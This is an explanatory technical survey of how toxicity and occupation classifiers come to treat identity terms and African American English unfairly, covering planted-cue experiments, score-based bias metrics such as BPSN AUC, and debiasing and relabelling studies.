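To measure the effect on the classifier, Dixon and colleagues put 51 common identity terms into templates, such as the harmless "I am a [identity] person, ask me anything" and the toxic "[identity] people are gross and universally terrible". This gave 77,000 examples, half of them toxic.

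They then calculated the false positive rate, the share of harmless texts that the classifier wrongly flags, for all the examples together (FPR) and for the examples with each term *t* (FPR*ₜ*). The false positive equality difference adds up the gaps between the two:

false positive equality difference = Σ |FPR − FPR*ₜ*|,

where the sum runs over all the terms. Suppose that a classifier wrongly flags 30% of harmless sentences with one term, 10% with another and 5% with a third, and that the overall rate is 15%. The difference is then 0.15 + 0.05 + 0.10 = 0.30. It would be zero if all three rates were equal, even if they were all very high.

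### Adding harmless text

Dixon and colleagues trained three versions of the same neural network. They trained the baseline on the original comments alone. For the balanced version, they added 4,620 harmless passages containing the over-represented identity terms, enough to lower each term's share of toxic texts to the dataset average. For the control, they added 4,620 random passages. By the estimate above, balancing "gay" alone would take about 3,200 extra passages, since 370 toxic comments are 9.6% of roughly 3,840.

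All the added passages came from Wikipedia articles, because harmless comments with these terms were scarce. The researchers assumed that encyclopedia text was not toxic, and a check of 1,000 passages found that 99.5% were not. They also balanced the terms separately for texts of different lengths, because toxic comments tend to be short. If the added passages containing "gay" had all been long, the network might still have classified short comments containing the word as toxic.

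Training a neural network involves chance, so the researchers trained each version ten times. The table includes the AUC, the probability that a classifier gives a randomly chosen toxic text a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one.

| Measure | Baseline | Balanced passages added | Random passages added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uneven false positives (sum of gaps) | 74.13 | 52.94 | 77.72 |
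| Uneven false negatives (sum of gaps) | 36.73 | 30.73 | 36.91 |
| AUC on ordinary comments | 0.960 | 0.959 | 0.957 |
| AUC on template sentences | 0.952 | 0.960 | 0.946 |

The balanced passages cut the false positive difference by 29% and hardly changed the AUC on ordinary comments. The false negative difference, which compares how often the classifier misses toxic sentences containing each term, fell slightly. Pinned AUC, a measure based on scores instead of labels, improved.

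The figure of 74.13 is too large for a single network. No gap can exceed 1, and the paper's charts cover 50 terms, so one network could not score above 50. The published figures are presumably sums over the ten training runs, although the paper does not state this. If so, the false positive rate for a typical term differed from the overall rate by about 15 percentage points in the baseline version and about 11 in the balanced one.

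Both versions with added text had the same number of extra passages, all from Wikipedia articles and nearly all harmless. The random passages in the control version did not help, so the improvement in the other version must come from which passages the researchers added, not from more data, more encyclopedia prose or a lower overall share of toxic texts. The control does not separate the effect of the identity terms from that of the matched lengths.

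The experiment is strong evidence that the imbalance in the comments caused part of the bias, but not all of it, because 71% of the false positive difference remained after balancing. The classifier may have learned that "gay" is harmless in encyclopedia prose without fully applying this to "I am a gay man". The exact figures also depend on how the templates are worded, and Seshadri and colleagues later changed the figures considerably by rewording the templates. The wording affects the comparison between the three versions less, because all three classified the same sentences.

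Dixon and colleagues distinguish such a bias from its effects on people. If a website deletes every comment with a high score, the bias makes it harder to discuss gay people there. If moderators instead read every comment before publication, starting with the highest scores, harmless comments containing "gay" may appear sooner than others.

### Pretraining as a second source

Adding harmless text may not work as well for a classifier built on a pretrained language model, which has already seen identity terms in billions of words. Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022), in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, used the same Wikipedia comments to separate the effect of pretraining from that of the comments. They trained two versions of RoBERTa on the comments, one pretrained and one starting from random weights, then removed comments that mentioned identity terms and trained each version again.

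When the model had no pretraining, removing every comment with an identity term from the training data completely changed the pattern of bias. The correlation between the terms' false positive rates before and after the removal was only 0.09. With pretraining, the correlation was 0.93, so the terms that had caused the most false positives still did, although the model had seen no labelled examples containing them. Steed and colleagues suspect that RoBERTa had learned from the web that people often use "gay" as an insult.

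A high correlation means that the pattern across terms persisted, but false positives could have become less frequent overall. In a separate statistical analysis of the pretrained models, a 10% reduction in mentions of a term was associated with a 7.2% reduction in its false positive rate.

The labelled comments were also enough to produce the bias without pretraining, since even a small number mentioning "gay" gave the model with random starting weights the same biases as the pretrained one. Either pretraining or the labelled comments can therefore be enough, so an experiment that removes only one of them may find little change even if both matter. The evidence from the model without pretraining is limited because that model labelled only 67.4% of comments correctly, compared with 94.3% for the pretrained one.

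These results are consistent with those of Dixon and colleagues, who added harmless uses of identity terms instead of removing all uses. If "gay" never appears in the labelled comments, training on them gives a classifier no examples to correct what it learned about the word earlier. But balancing the data did not always help either. Steed and colleagues evened out the number of "she" and "he" biographies within each occupation in the dataset of De-Arteaga and colleagues, and the pretrained model's gender gaps stayed almost the same. They point out that balancing changes how often words occur with a label but not the sentences around them.

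Reducing the bias of the pretrained model had little effect in their tests. After they applied a method that removes gender associations from word representations, the classifier was still 1.3 times as likely to recognise a surgeon from a "he" biography as from a "she" biography. *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2020) reports more success from first training the language model on another task with a penalty for bias, then training it on the final task without the penalty. Some of the reduction in bias carries over to final tasks such as hate speech detection.

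Pretraining may matter more for a language model that classifies from a prompt, since it has no labelled training set that could override earlier associations. *Evaluating Gender Bias Transfer between Pre-trained and Prompt Adapted Language Models* found that the biases of pretrained models such as Mistral carry over when people adapt them with prompts, in contrast to the earlier results for models with further training.

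### Planted cues

Researchers can rarely be sure that they have found every cue in natural data, or that a cue is truly irrelevant. To avoid this problem, they choose a word unrelated to the label, insert it mostly into texts with one label, and train a classifier on the result. If the classifier's output then changes depending on whether the word is present, the planted correlation is the obvious cause.

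In *Navigating the Shortcut Maze*, Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2024) planted seven types of cue in reviews and other short texts. The simplest was the word "honestly". They deleted it from a set of business reviews rated one to five stars, then inserted it with a probability of 0% for one-star reviews, 25% for two, 50% for three, 75% for four and 100% for five. They also made a reversed test set, in which every one-star review contained the word and no five-star review did.

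The word "honestly" is a strong cue. If the five ratings are equally common, random guessing is right 20% of the time, while a classifier that predicted five stars whenever the word appeared and one star otherwise would be right 40% of the time. On the reversed test set, that classifier would always be wrong. BERT's accuracy was 63.4% when the cue followed the training pattern and 36.4% when it was reversed, so BERT used both the word and the rest of the review.

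Zhou and colleagues also tested less obvious cues. They replaced "honestly" with one of 15 similar phrases, such as "frankly speaking". They added the sentence "I wrote this review in [place]", usually naming a country in high-rated reviews and a city in low-rated ones. They also had a language model rewrite reviews in formal or casual English, or in the style of Shakespeare or Hemingway. The table shows how much lower each model's macro F1, a measure of accuracy that gives every label equal weight, was on the reversed test set of business reviews than on the normal one.

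| Planted cue | BERT | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Honestly" | 0.310 | 0.042 | 0.562 | 0.099 |
| Phrases like "honestly" | 0.203 | 0.059 | 0.142 | 0.010 |
| Country or city | 0.334 | 0.043 | 0.069 | 0.019 |
| Formal or casual style | 0.215 | 0.030 | 0.100 | 0.251 |
| Shakespeare or Hemingway | 0.334 | 0.054 | 0.134 | 0.084 |

None of the countries and cities in the test reviews appeared in the training reviews. BERT could not have memorised them as cues, so it must have learned that countries in general went with high ratings. Counting individual words would not reveal such a cue, since each place name was rare.

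The Llama models mostly resisted the cues better than BERT, but larger or newer models were not always more resistant. Llama 3 8B did worst of the four on formal and casual style. The largest number in the table, 0.562 for Llama 2 13B, is less reliable than it looks because the fall was not statistically significant.

Zhou and colleagues also tested three training methods meant to prevent reliance on spurious correlations, and none worked against every cue. One, A2R, selects the sentences that matter for the label and ignores the others. Its score fell by only 0.004 when the cue was the sentence about countries and cities. But when the cue was the style of Shakespeare or Hemingway, which runs through every sentence, its score fell by 0.362, slightly more than BERT's.

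These models are now several generations old. The gap between the two test sets also overstates the harm in ordinary use, because it includes both the help a model gets when the cue matches the label and the errors it makes when the cue is reversed.

### How many examples it takes

Planting cues also lets researchers vary how often a cue appears in the training data. In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) replaced actors' names in film reviews so that one name occurred only in positive reviews and another only in negative ones. They trained GPT-2, a small language model, on 24,862 reviews, of which 0.3%, or about 75, contained a planted name. They tested it on the same reviews with different names.

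| Correct label of the review | Accuracy with the original name | With the "positive" name | With the "negative" name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 84.1% | 96.8% | 54.3% |
| Negative | 69.9% | 33.4% | 87.4% |

A misleading name therefore lowered accuracy by about 33 percentage points on average. When 1% of the training reviews contained a planted name, GPT-2 misclassified every review with a misleading name. At 0.1%, or about 25 reviews, the effect was still considerable. Even when 20% of a name's appearances were in reviews of the other kind, accuracy at the 0.1% level fell by four points.

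For comparison, "gay" occurred in 0.5% of the Wikipedia comments, so natural cues can easily be common enough to affect a classifier. GPT-2 was also easy to mislead, because Eshuijs and colleagues had cut the reviews to about two sentences around the name, which left little other evidence, and the model was right only 77% of the time with the original names.

More recent language models can be just as vulnerable when developers use a training method that needs less computation. In *LoRA Users Beware*, Sekhsaria, Mateos Salles and colleagues (2025) studied low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves a model's original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. They planted a single token, such as part of a date, in training texts with one label. In the published results, a normally trained model put 14,003 of 25,000 texts in one class and 10,997 in the other. A model trained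 with a token planted in the first class put 24,686 texts in that class, and one trained with a token planted in the second class put 24,488 there.

An attacker could exploit this by slipping such texts into a training set. *Paraphrasing Away Malicious Tokens* points out that the same thing can happen by accident, for example if all the examples of one label come from a source that stamps a date on every page.

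### Planted and natural cues

A planted cue may be easier to learn than a natural one. Zhou and colleagues criticise earlier studies for adding letters or punctuation marks to the start or end of a text, because they consider such cues unrealistically simple. The same objection applies to their own cue, a sentence about where the reviewer was writing, because it always comes first and has the same form.

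Natural cues also overlap more with other cues than planted ones do. Toxic comments that mention gay people often contain insults, and a classifier can use those instead of the identity term. Researchers insert a planted word regardless of what else the review says, so few other words carry the same information. The overlap among natural cues may be one reason Ravuru and Srivastava found natural patterns that correlated strongly with a label but had no effect on the model.

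A model can also need fewer examples to learn a natural cue than a planted one. A pretrained model may already associate "gay" with insults, as in the experiment by Steed and colleagues, while it has no particular association with "honestly". It may then need very few labelled examples, or none, to rely on "gay". Results with planted cues show what kinds of cue a model can learn and roughly how many examples are enough, but they are poor estimates of how much a particular classifier relies on a natural cue.

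### Rewriting pronouns in pretraining text

Because pretraining is a possible source of bias, researchers have also edited the unlabeled text that language models first learn from. Repeating a whole pretraining run is very expensive. In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) avoided this by starting from a copy of a model saved partway through pretraining, editing the next batch of documents and resuming training on the edited batch.

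They used two versions of the language model OLMo 2, with 1 billion and 7 billion weights. To measure gender bias, they gave the models sentences such as "The developer argued with the designer because she did not like the design" and asked which person the pronoun referred to. Each sentence also appeared with the other pronoun. They defined bias as the difference in accuracy between sentences that fitted a job's gender stereotype and sentences that went against it.

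Nadkarni and colleagues identified the jobs where a model was right with the stereotypical pronoun and wrong with the other one. They then searched the next batch of training data for documents that mentioned these jobs and swapped all the stereotypical pronouns in them, for example changing "he" to "she" for jobs held mostly by men. The edits affected 4.5% to 12.1% of the documents but at most 0.7% of the tokens.

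The bias fell in both models, for both stereotypically male and stereotypically female jobs. It fell more in the smaller model, which had been more biased at the start. A 2023 study by Biderman and colleagues had already reduced gender bias by swapping pronouns late in pretraining, so the result holds for more than one family of models and more than one stage of training.

Nadkarni and colleagues also retrained the models on the original, unedited documents, for the same reason that the toxicity experiment included random passages. They had selected sentences on which the model was biased at one moment, and some of that bias would probably have disappeared by chance after any further training. They repeated every run three times because even identical runs gave slightly different results.

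The tests of the larger model used only 29 sentence pairs for male stereotypes and 18 for female ones. The edits also changed how common "he" and "she" were in the batch as a whole. Swapping the same number of pronouns in documents about other subjects would be a stricter control, because it would test whether the link between pronouns and jobs is what matters. Some bias remained after the edits, perhaps because the models had learned it from earlier batches.

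It is also unclear how far the result applies to text classifiers. Working out whom a pronoun refers to is a different task from labelling a biography or a comment, and the models were at an early stage of pretraining. Steed and colleagues found that changing a pretrained model often made little difference once it had been trained on labelled examples. Testing whether the result carries over would require building classifiers from both the edited and unedited models and comparing their errors.

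Few researchers can run this kind of experiment on pretraining data, because it requires copies of the model saved during pretraining, the full training text and the exact order in which the model saw it. OLMo's developers publish all of this, but most companies do not. Even the simpler experiment on Wikipedia comments required access to the labelled data and retraining the classifier, which outsiders can't do with a commercial service.

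## Error rates on real texts by group

Outsiders can compare a classifier's error rates across groups without retraining it. They collect real texts and record which groups each text mentions or which group its writer belongs to. Nobody edits the texts, so the method avoids unnatural sentences and invalid swaps. It also works for dialect, which a tester can't change by swapping one word. But it depends on accurate labels, because it counts any disagreement between the classifier and the people who labelled the text as an error.

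### Civil Comments

Much of this research uses Civil Comments, a set of 1.8 million comments from online forums that Borkan, Dixon and colleagues introduced in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (2019). Online workers rated the toxicity of every comment. For 450,000 comments, they also chose from lists to answer questions about gender, sexual orientation, religion, race and disability, such as "What genders are referenced in the comment?" People can recognise references that a search for identity terms would miss, for example that a comment about same-sex marriage refers to gay people, or that one about people without a god refers to atheists.

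| Comments that mention | Number | Share that are toxic |
|---|---|---|
| Homosexual people | 10,997 | 28.4% |
| Heterosexual people | 1,291 | 22.8% |
| Transgender people | 2,499 | 21.3% |
| Men | 44,484 | 15.0% |
| Women | 53,429 | 13.7% |
| (All comments) | 1,804,875 | 8.0% |

Overall accuracy is a poor measure on such data because a classifier that labels every comment harmless is right 92% of the time. False positive rates are more useful, but they depend on the score above which a comment counts as toxic, and each website can set that threshold itself.

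### Measures based on scores

Borkan and colleagues avoided the choice of threshold by comparing scores directly. Their main tool is the AUC, which is 1 if every toxic comment outscores every harmless one and 0.5 for guessing. For each group, they divided the comments into those that mention the group and the rest, which they called the background, and calculated three AUCs:

- Subgroup AUC compares toxic and harmless comments that all mention the group.
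- Background-positive subgroup-negative (BPSN) AUC compares toxic background comments with harmless comments about the group. A low value means that harmless comments about the group often outscore toxic comments about other things, so false positives are likely.
- Background-negative subgroup-positive (BNSP) AUC compares harmless background comments with toxic comments about the group. A low value means that the classifier is likely to miss toxic comments about the group.

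A fourth measure, the average equality gap, compares comments that have the same label:

average equality gap = 1/2 − P(a background comment scores higher than a comment about the group).

Researchers calculate this measure once for toxic comments and once for harmless ones. It is zero if neither the comments about the group nor the background comments with the same label tend to score higher, and 0.5 if every comment about the group scores higher than every such background comment. For toxic comments, it also equals the share caught in the group minus the share caught in the background, averaged over all thresholds.

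The following example, with invented scores for 16 comments, shows why one AUC is not enough.

| | Harmless comments | Toxic comments |
|---|---|---|
| About the group | 0.55, 0.60, 0.65, 0.70 | 0.80, 0.85, 0.90, 0.95 |
| Background | 0.05, 0.10, 0.20, 0.30 | 0.50, 0.58, 0.68, 0.88 |

Every toxic comment about the group outscores every harmless one about it, so the subgroup AUC is a perfect 1. The BNSP AUC is also 1. The BPSN AUC compares the four toxic background comments with the four harmless comments about the group, which makes 16 pairs. The toxic comment with a score of 0.50 outscores none of the harmless ones, 0.58 outscores one, 0.68 outscores three and 0.88 outscores all four. The toxic comment scores higher in 8 of the 16 pairs, so the BPSN AUC is 0.5, no better than guessing.

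No threshold works for both sets of comments. At a threshold of 0.5, a website would flag all four harmless comments about the group, and at 0.75 it would miss three of the four toxic background comments. The average equality gap is 0.5 for the harmless comments and 0.375 for the toxic ones, so the classifier scores comments about this group too high whether or not they are toxic.

The average equality gap can also detect a shift too small to put any comments in the wrong order. Such a shift may not matter to a website that only removes comments above a threshold. None of the four measures detects when a classifier's scores for one group are more spread out around the same average, as long as the toxic and harmless scores do not overlap.

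### Results on Civil Comments

Borkan and colleagues compared the first and sixth versions of Perspective's toxicity model. On template sentences with the word "homosexual", the first version had a subgroup AUC of 0.98 but a BPSN AUC of only 0.43. This means that in more than half of comparisons, it gave a harmless sentence with the word a higher toxicity score than a toxic sentence about another group. Between the two versions, the developers added harmless training texts with such words, the remedy that Dixon and colleagues had tested. The sixth version had a BPSN AUC of 0.91.

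On real comments, the measures were generally lower than on templates and varied more between groups. The bias towards toxicity was strongest for comments about black, gay and Jewish people. The sixth version did better than the first on comments under 100 characters, where the developers had concentrated the extra training texts, but there was little change over comments of all lengths.

More recent classifiers have the same weakness. Surana (2026), in *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention*, trained DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, on 160,000 of the comments. The model's overall AUC was 0.940. Surana then trained it again with more weight on comments from rarer combinations of identity and label.

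| Group mentioned | Test comments | Subgroup AUC | BPSN AUC | BPSN AUC after reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 146 | 0.756 | 0.764 | 0.822 |
| White | 276 | 0.763 | 0.780 | 0.884 |
| Gay or lesbian | 129 | 0.848 | 0.801 | 0.917 |
| Muslim | 247 | 0.868 | 0.823 | 0.910 |
| Jewish | 83 | 0.885 | 0.850 | 0.928 |
| Female | 566 | 0.902 | 0.880 | 0.940 |
| Christian | 474 | 0.933 | 0.912 | 0.972 |

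Reweighting made false positives less likely for every group, but it also made the classifier more likely to miss toxic comments. For comments about white people, the BNSP AUC fell from 0.948 to 0.830. The subgroup AUCs did not change, so the classifier got no better at telling toxic from harmless comments about the same group.

The low subgroup AUCs for black and white people suggest that something besides a fixed effect of the words for race must also be making these comments hard to classify. If the word "black" simply added the same amount to every score, toxic and harmless comments about black people would keep their order, and the subgroup AUC would not fall. DistilBERT gave a 68% probability of being toxic to one comment that the workers had labelled harmless, "Cops shoot white folks about half as often as black folks". The word "shoot" may have contributed as much as the words for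 race.

Surana also found that the model's probabilities were less accurate for comments that mention a group. The average difference between the model's confidence and how often it was right was 0.010 for background comments, 0.095 for comments about black people and 0.144 for comments about Jewish people. Small samples explain part of the larger differences. With 83 comments spread over up to 15 probability ranges, even a well-calibrated model would show sizeable differences by chance.

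### The problem with pinned AUC

Dixon and colleagues originally used a single measure, pinned AUC. To calculate it, they combined the texts about a group with an equal number drawn at random from the whole test set, then took the AUC of the mixture. Many of the same researchers soon withdrew their support for it. In *Limitations of Pinned AUC for Measuring Unintended Bias*, Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019) showed that pinned AUC is a weighted average of four AUCs: one within each half of the mixture and two between the halves. The weights depend on how many toxic and harmless texts each half contains.

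In the invented example, with the background comments as the random half, each of the four AUCs has a weight of 25%. Three equal 1 and the BPSN AUC is 0.5, so the pinned AUC is 0.875. If two thirds of the comments about the group are toxic instead of half, with the same range of scores, there are fewer harmless comments about the group to compare. The weight of the BPSN AUC then falls to 17%, and the pinned AUC rises to 0.91. The classifier appears less biased even though the way it scores comments has not changed.

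Borkan and colleagues produced the same effect with Perspective by removing half of the non-toxic template sentences containing "gay", which raised the first version's pinned AUC for that word from 0.87 to 0.91. The earlier results were sound because half of the original templates for every term were toxic. But in Civil Comments the toxic share differs widely between groups, so pinned AUC can't compare them fairly.

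### Worst-group accuracy

*WILDS* (2020), a set of benchmarks for classifiers whose test data differ from their training data, includes a version of Civil Comments with 450,000 comments. It combines eight identities (male, female, LGBTQ, Christian, Muslim, other religions, black and white) with the two labels to make 16 groups, such as harmless comments that mention Muslims. A comment can belong to several groups. Worst-group accuracy, the classifier's lowest accuracy on any of these groups, gives researchers a single number for comparing training methods.

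Measuring errors separately for harmless and toxic comments matters because opposite errors can cancel out in overall accuracy. A classifier could be 85% accurate on comments about each of two religions, yet wrongly flag harmless comments about one and miss toxic comments about the other.

Classifiers still do far worse on their worst group than on average. In *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise*, Jo, Kim and colleagues (2026) compared 12 training methods. Ordinary training gave an average accuracy of 92.1% and a worst-group accuracy of 58.6%. The best method raised worst-group accuracy to 72.9% and lowered the average to 90.9%. Ravuru and Srivastava measured worst-group accuracies of 59% for BERT and 56% for RoBERTa with ordinary training. One classifier in *Fisher-Glass Learning* (2026) did worst on harmless comments that mention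 black people, labelling only 44% of them correctly.

Progress has been slow, and *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) notes that most methods have difficulty scoring above the low 70s. It also reports results for a version with 4 groups instead of 16, and figures from the two versions are not comparable.

*Bayesian Learning to Select Fair Classifiers* (2026) examines language models that classify from a prompt. It reuses 56 older models' answers to questions about 2,000 of the comments, half of which mention black people and half white people, and compares how often each model called comments toxic in the two halves. One Cohere model's rates differed by only 1 percentage point, but its accuracy was 29.7%. A model could get almost the same accuracy by calling every comment toxic, since 29.4% of them were. A small difference between groups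 is therefore reassuring only if the classifier is also accurate.

### How researchers identify dialect

Error rates can also reveal bias against the people who write a text. Twitter accounts rarely state the owner's race, so two studies in 2019 used dialect as a proxy for race. Both used a language model that Blodgett and colleagues built in 2016 from tweets with known locations. Blodgett's team matched each location to census data on race and ethnicity, found which words were associated with each group, and used those words to estimate how much of a tweet's language was typical of each group.

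Many African Americans write in African American English only sometimes or never, and some people who write in it are not African American. The results are therefore about the dialect, and they apply to African Americans as a group only to the extent that its members write in it.

### False positives in African American English

In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) trained one classifier on Davidson's collection of tweets and another on Founta's, the same collections used to train the BERT models in HateCheck. The first classifier wrongly labelled 46.3% of the inoffensive tweets in African American English as offensive, compared with 9.0% of those in white-aligned English, the dialect typical of white users. The second wrongly labelled 26.0% and 4.5% of such tweets, respectively, as abusive.

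The first classifier was nevertheless more accurate on African American English, at 94.3% against 87.5%. More than three quarters of Davidson's tweets are labeled "offensive", and tweets in African American English are labeled that way especially often, so a classifier that flags nearly all tweets in African American English will usually match the labels. Comparing accuracy alone would have suggested a bias in the opposite direction.

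Sap and colleagues also ran the classifiers on tweets from 4,132 people who had reported their own race in a survey. The first classifier gave the label "offensive" an average probability of 20.0% for tweets by African Americans and 13.5% for tweets by white people. In a separate collection sorted by dialect, the averages were 38.7% and 18.5%. The smaller gap by race makes sense if many African American users do not tweet in African American English. These tweets had no toxicity labels, so the comparison assumes that both groups write offensive tweets at the same rate.

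Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, extended the comparison to five collections of tweets. For each collection, they trained a simple classifier on the words and short phrases, then compared how often it flagged tweets from two groups of users. One group mostly used language that Blodgett's model associates with black people, and the other mostly used language it associates with white people. The table shows the main results.

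| Training data | Label | Black-aligned tweets flagged | White-aligned tweets flagged | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson | Offensive | 17.3% | 6.5% | 2.7 |
| Davidson | Hate speech | 4.9% | 1.9% | 2.6 |
| Founta | Abusive | 17.8% | 8.0% | 2.2 |
| Founta | Hate speech | 11.1% | 6.1% | 1.8 |
| Waseem | Sexism | 2.3% | 1.2% | 2.0 |
| Waseem and Hovy | Sexism | 8.3% | 4.8% | 1.7 |
| Golbeck | Harassment | 3.2% | 2.3% | 1.4 |

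The flag rates could differ because the two sets of users choose different words. Davidson and colleagues therefore repeated the test on tweets that all contained the same word, either a common sexist insult or a form of the n-word that many African Americans use casually. Most of the gaps shrank, and a few reversed. Among tweets containing the sexist insult, the Founta classifier labelled 7.4% of black-aligned tweets and 2.7% of white-aligned ones as hate speech. But it labelled nearly all the rest as abusive, so the overall share of flagged tweets was almost the same for both sets.

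These two words do not explain the whole gap in the first test. The Davidson classifier's flag rates for the two groups, with both labels combined, differ by about 14 percentage points. The words appear in about 4% of black-aligned tweets and less than 1% of white-aligned ones, so even flagging every tweet with either word would account for only about 3 of those points. Other swear words could account for more. Subject matter may also contribute, since *Examining Racial Bias in an Online Abuse Corpus with Structural Topic Modeling* (2020) found that some topics in Founta's tweets were associated with African American English and more likely to be labelled abusive.

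### Telling annotators about dialect

The classifiers may have learned this bias from the people who labelled the tweets. Sap and colleagues tested this by asking online workers to judge 1,351 tweets. They showed one group only the tweet, told a second group its likely dialect as well, and asked a third to consider the author's likely race. The table shows how often workers answered yes about tweets in African American English.

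| Question | Tweet only | Told the dialect | Told to consider race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could anyone find it offensive? | 42.5% | 33.1% | 30.1% |
| Is it offensive to you? | 26.9% | 23.2% | 18.0% |

The tweets were the same in all three conditions, so the extra information made the workers judge them more leniently. However, the effect of dialect on whether the workers themselves were offended was small enough to be due to chance. The experiment does not show which answers were right. Three quarters of the workers were white, and some may have answered leniently to avoid seeming prejudiced. But the original annotators had no information about the author, and many of their labels would probably have been different if they had.

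### When the test set has the same bias

Biased labels can hide a classifier's bias, because the same annotators usually label the training data and the test set. Suppose that a test set contains 1,000 tweets in African American English. Only 200 are offensive, but annotators who misread the dialect also label 200 harmless ones as offensive. A classifier that has learned to make the same mistakes and flags exactly those 400 tweets gets a perfect score. Its measured false positive rate is zero, but its true rate is 25%, because it flagged 200 of the 800 harmless tweets.

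A fairer classifier that flags only the 200 offensive tweets would look worse on this test set, with a measured accuracy of 80%, and would appear to miss half of the offensive tweets. Dialect looks like a valid cue here because it helps predict the labels, and a developer who chose between the two classifiers by test score would pick the biased one.

The 46.3% false positive rate that Sap and colleagues measured covers only tweets that the annotators had labelled inoffensive. It therefore excludes any harmless tweets that both the annotators and the classifier labelled offensive.

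### Debiasing and relabelling

Zhou, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection*, tested whether automatic methods could remove dialect bias without changing the labels. They trained RoBERTa on Founta's tweets in several ways. In one, they trained it together with a second model that was given only the estimated dialect of each tweet, then discarded the second model. The second model was meant to capture whatever dialect can predict, so that RoBERTa would learn from other evidence. Other methods kept only a third of the training tweets. One of these, AFLite, discards tweets that simple classifiers label correctly, because those tweets may contain spurious cues. Another keeps the tweets that are hardest for RoBERTa to classify.

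Zhou and colleagues compared these methods with relabelling. They used GPT-3 to translate tweets from African American English into white-aligned English, and if a classifier classified the translation as harmless, they changed the original tweet's label from toxic to harmless. This changed the labels of 954 of the 8,260 tweets in the dialect that were labelled toxic. They checked 50 of the changes by hand and agreed with 84% of them.

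| Training method | False positive rate, African American English | Tweets flagged, African American authors | Tweets flagged, white authors | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 16.8% | 12.6% | 7.2% | 5.4 |
| With a dialect-only model | 16.1% | 12.6% | 7.5% | 5.1 |
| Random third of tweets | 16.7% | 13.2% | 8.3% | 5.0 |
| AFLite | 16.8% | 11.6% | 7.3% | 4.3 |
| Hardest third of tweets | 13.7% | 11.7% | 6.4% | 5.3 |
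| Relabelled tweets | 12.7% | 10.6% | 6.9% | 3.7 |

The dialect-only model hardly helped, and its gap was no smaller than that of a model trained on a random third of the tweets. Training on the hardest tweets reduced false positives in the dialect but barely changed the gap between users of different self-reported races. Relabelling did best on both measures, although it changed only about 1% of the training labels.

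A likely reason is that the automatic methods still treat the existing labels as correct. If a model is trained to reproduce biased labels but can't use the overall dialect to predict them, it can use particular spellings and phrases that go with that dialect. Relabelling makes these cues less useful for predicting the labels.

Relabelling lowered F1, a combined measure of false alarms and missed toxicity, from 92.3 to 91.6, but Zhou and colleagues caution that the test labels have the same bias. They also warn against using their translation method in practice, because GPT-3 was probably trained on little African American English. They recommend asking speakers of the dialect to label the tweets.

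### Occupations from biographies

*Bias in Bios*, the study of occupations mentioned earlier, has more objective labels than the toxicity studies, where people often disagree about the correct label. De-Arteaga and colleagues collected 397,340 online biographies by searching an archive of web pages for lines that began with a name and a job title, such as "Nancy Lee is a registered nurse". They removed this first sentence and trained classifiers to predict the person's occupation, out of 28 options, from the rest of the biography. They used pronouns to identify each person as a woman or a man.

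The true positive rate is the share of people in an occupation whom the classifier correctly assigns to it. De-Arteaga and colleagues subtracted the rate for men from the rate for women in each occupation. A word-counting classifier recognised 71% of male surgeons and 54.5% of female ones, a gap of −16.5 points. Women made up 14.6% of the surgeons in the test set, so their share of the correctly recognised surgeons was

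(0.146 × 0.545) / (0.146 × 0.545 + 0.854 × 0.71) = 11.6%.

Across the 28 occupations, the correlation between the gap and the percentage of women in the occupation was 0.85. In a simulation where only the people recognised in one round became candidates in the next, the imbalance kept growing.

To test whether gender words mattered, De-Arteaga and colleagues removed first names from the test biographies and swapped male and female pronouns and titles. The word-counting classifier changed its prediction for 5.5% of biographies, and a neural network did so for 4.6%. The word-counting classifier had labelled some female surgeons as physicians or professors, but labelled them as surgeons once their pronouns were male.

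They then deleted names, pronouns and titles from the biographies and trained the classifiers again. Overall accuracy stayed about the same and the gaps shrank, but some remained very large. The correlation with the percentage of women fell only from 0.85 to 0.74. The remaining text still contained evidence of gender, since a classifier trained to predict gender from it was right 68.2% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. The words that helped it most included "women", "husband" and "mother".

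The remaining gaps have at least two possible causes. The occupation classifier may rely on an irrelevant cue by using words such as "husband" as a substitute for "she". But men and women in the same occupation may also have different specialities or describe their work differently. If female surgeons write about teaching more often than male surgeons do, for example, a classifier with no information about gender could still mistake more of the women for professors.

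### Other causes of a gap

Error rates can differ between groups even when a classifier ignores identity terms. Suppose a toxicity classifier flags every heated comment and no calm ones. All calm comments are harmless, and 60% of heated comments are toxic, whichever group they mention. Heated comments make up 100 of 1,000 comments about gardeners and 400 of 1,000 about gay people.

| | Comments about gardeners | Comments about gay people |
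|---|---|---|
| Toxic | 60 | 240 |
| Harmless | 940 | 760 |
| Harmless but flagged | 40 | 160 |
| False positive rate | 4.3% | 21.1% |

The false positive rate is about five times as high for comments about gay people as for comments about gardeners, because more of the harmless ones are heated. The shares of toxic comments, 24% and 6%, are close to those in Civil Comments for comments about homosexual people and for all comments. The BPSN AUC would also be lower for comments about gay people, because it compares these heated harmless comments with toxic ones. It depends on how hard the harmless comments about a group are to classify, not on how many there are.

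The source of a text can also affect how hard it is to classify. In *Something Just Like TRuST* (2025), accuracy at detecting toxicity ranged from 41% to 100% across the groups the texts were about. GPT-3 wrote about 40% of the test texts, and accuracy on these was about 20% higher than on texts by people. A classifier could therefore appear to treat a group better because more of the texts about that group were machine-written.

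Label errors can create a gap as well as hide one. Surana's list of DistilBERT's mistakes includes a flagged comment about "the Nazi scum in Charlottesville" that was labeled harmless. Many readers would call that phrase an insult, so the label may be wrong. If such errors are more common in comments about race, they raise the measured error rate for those comments even when the classifier is right.

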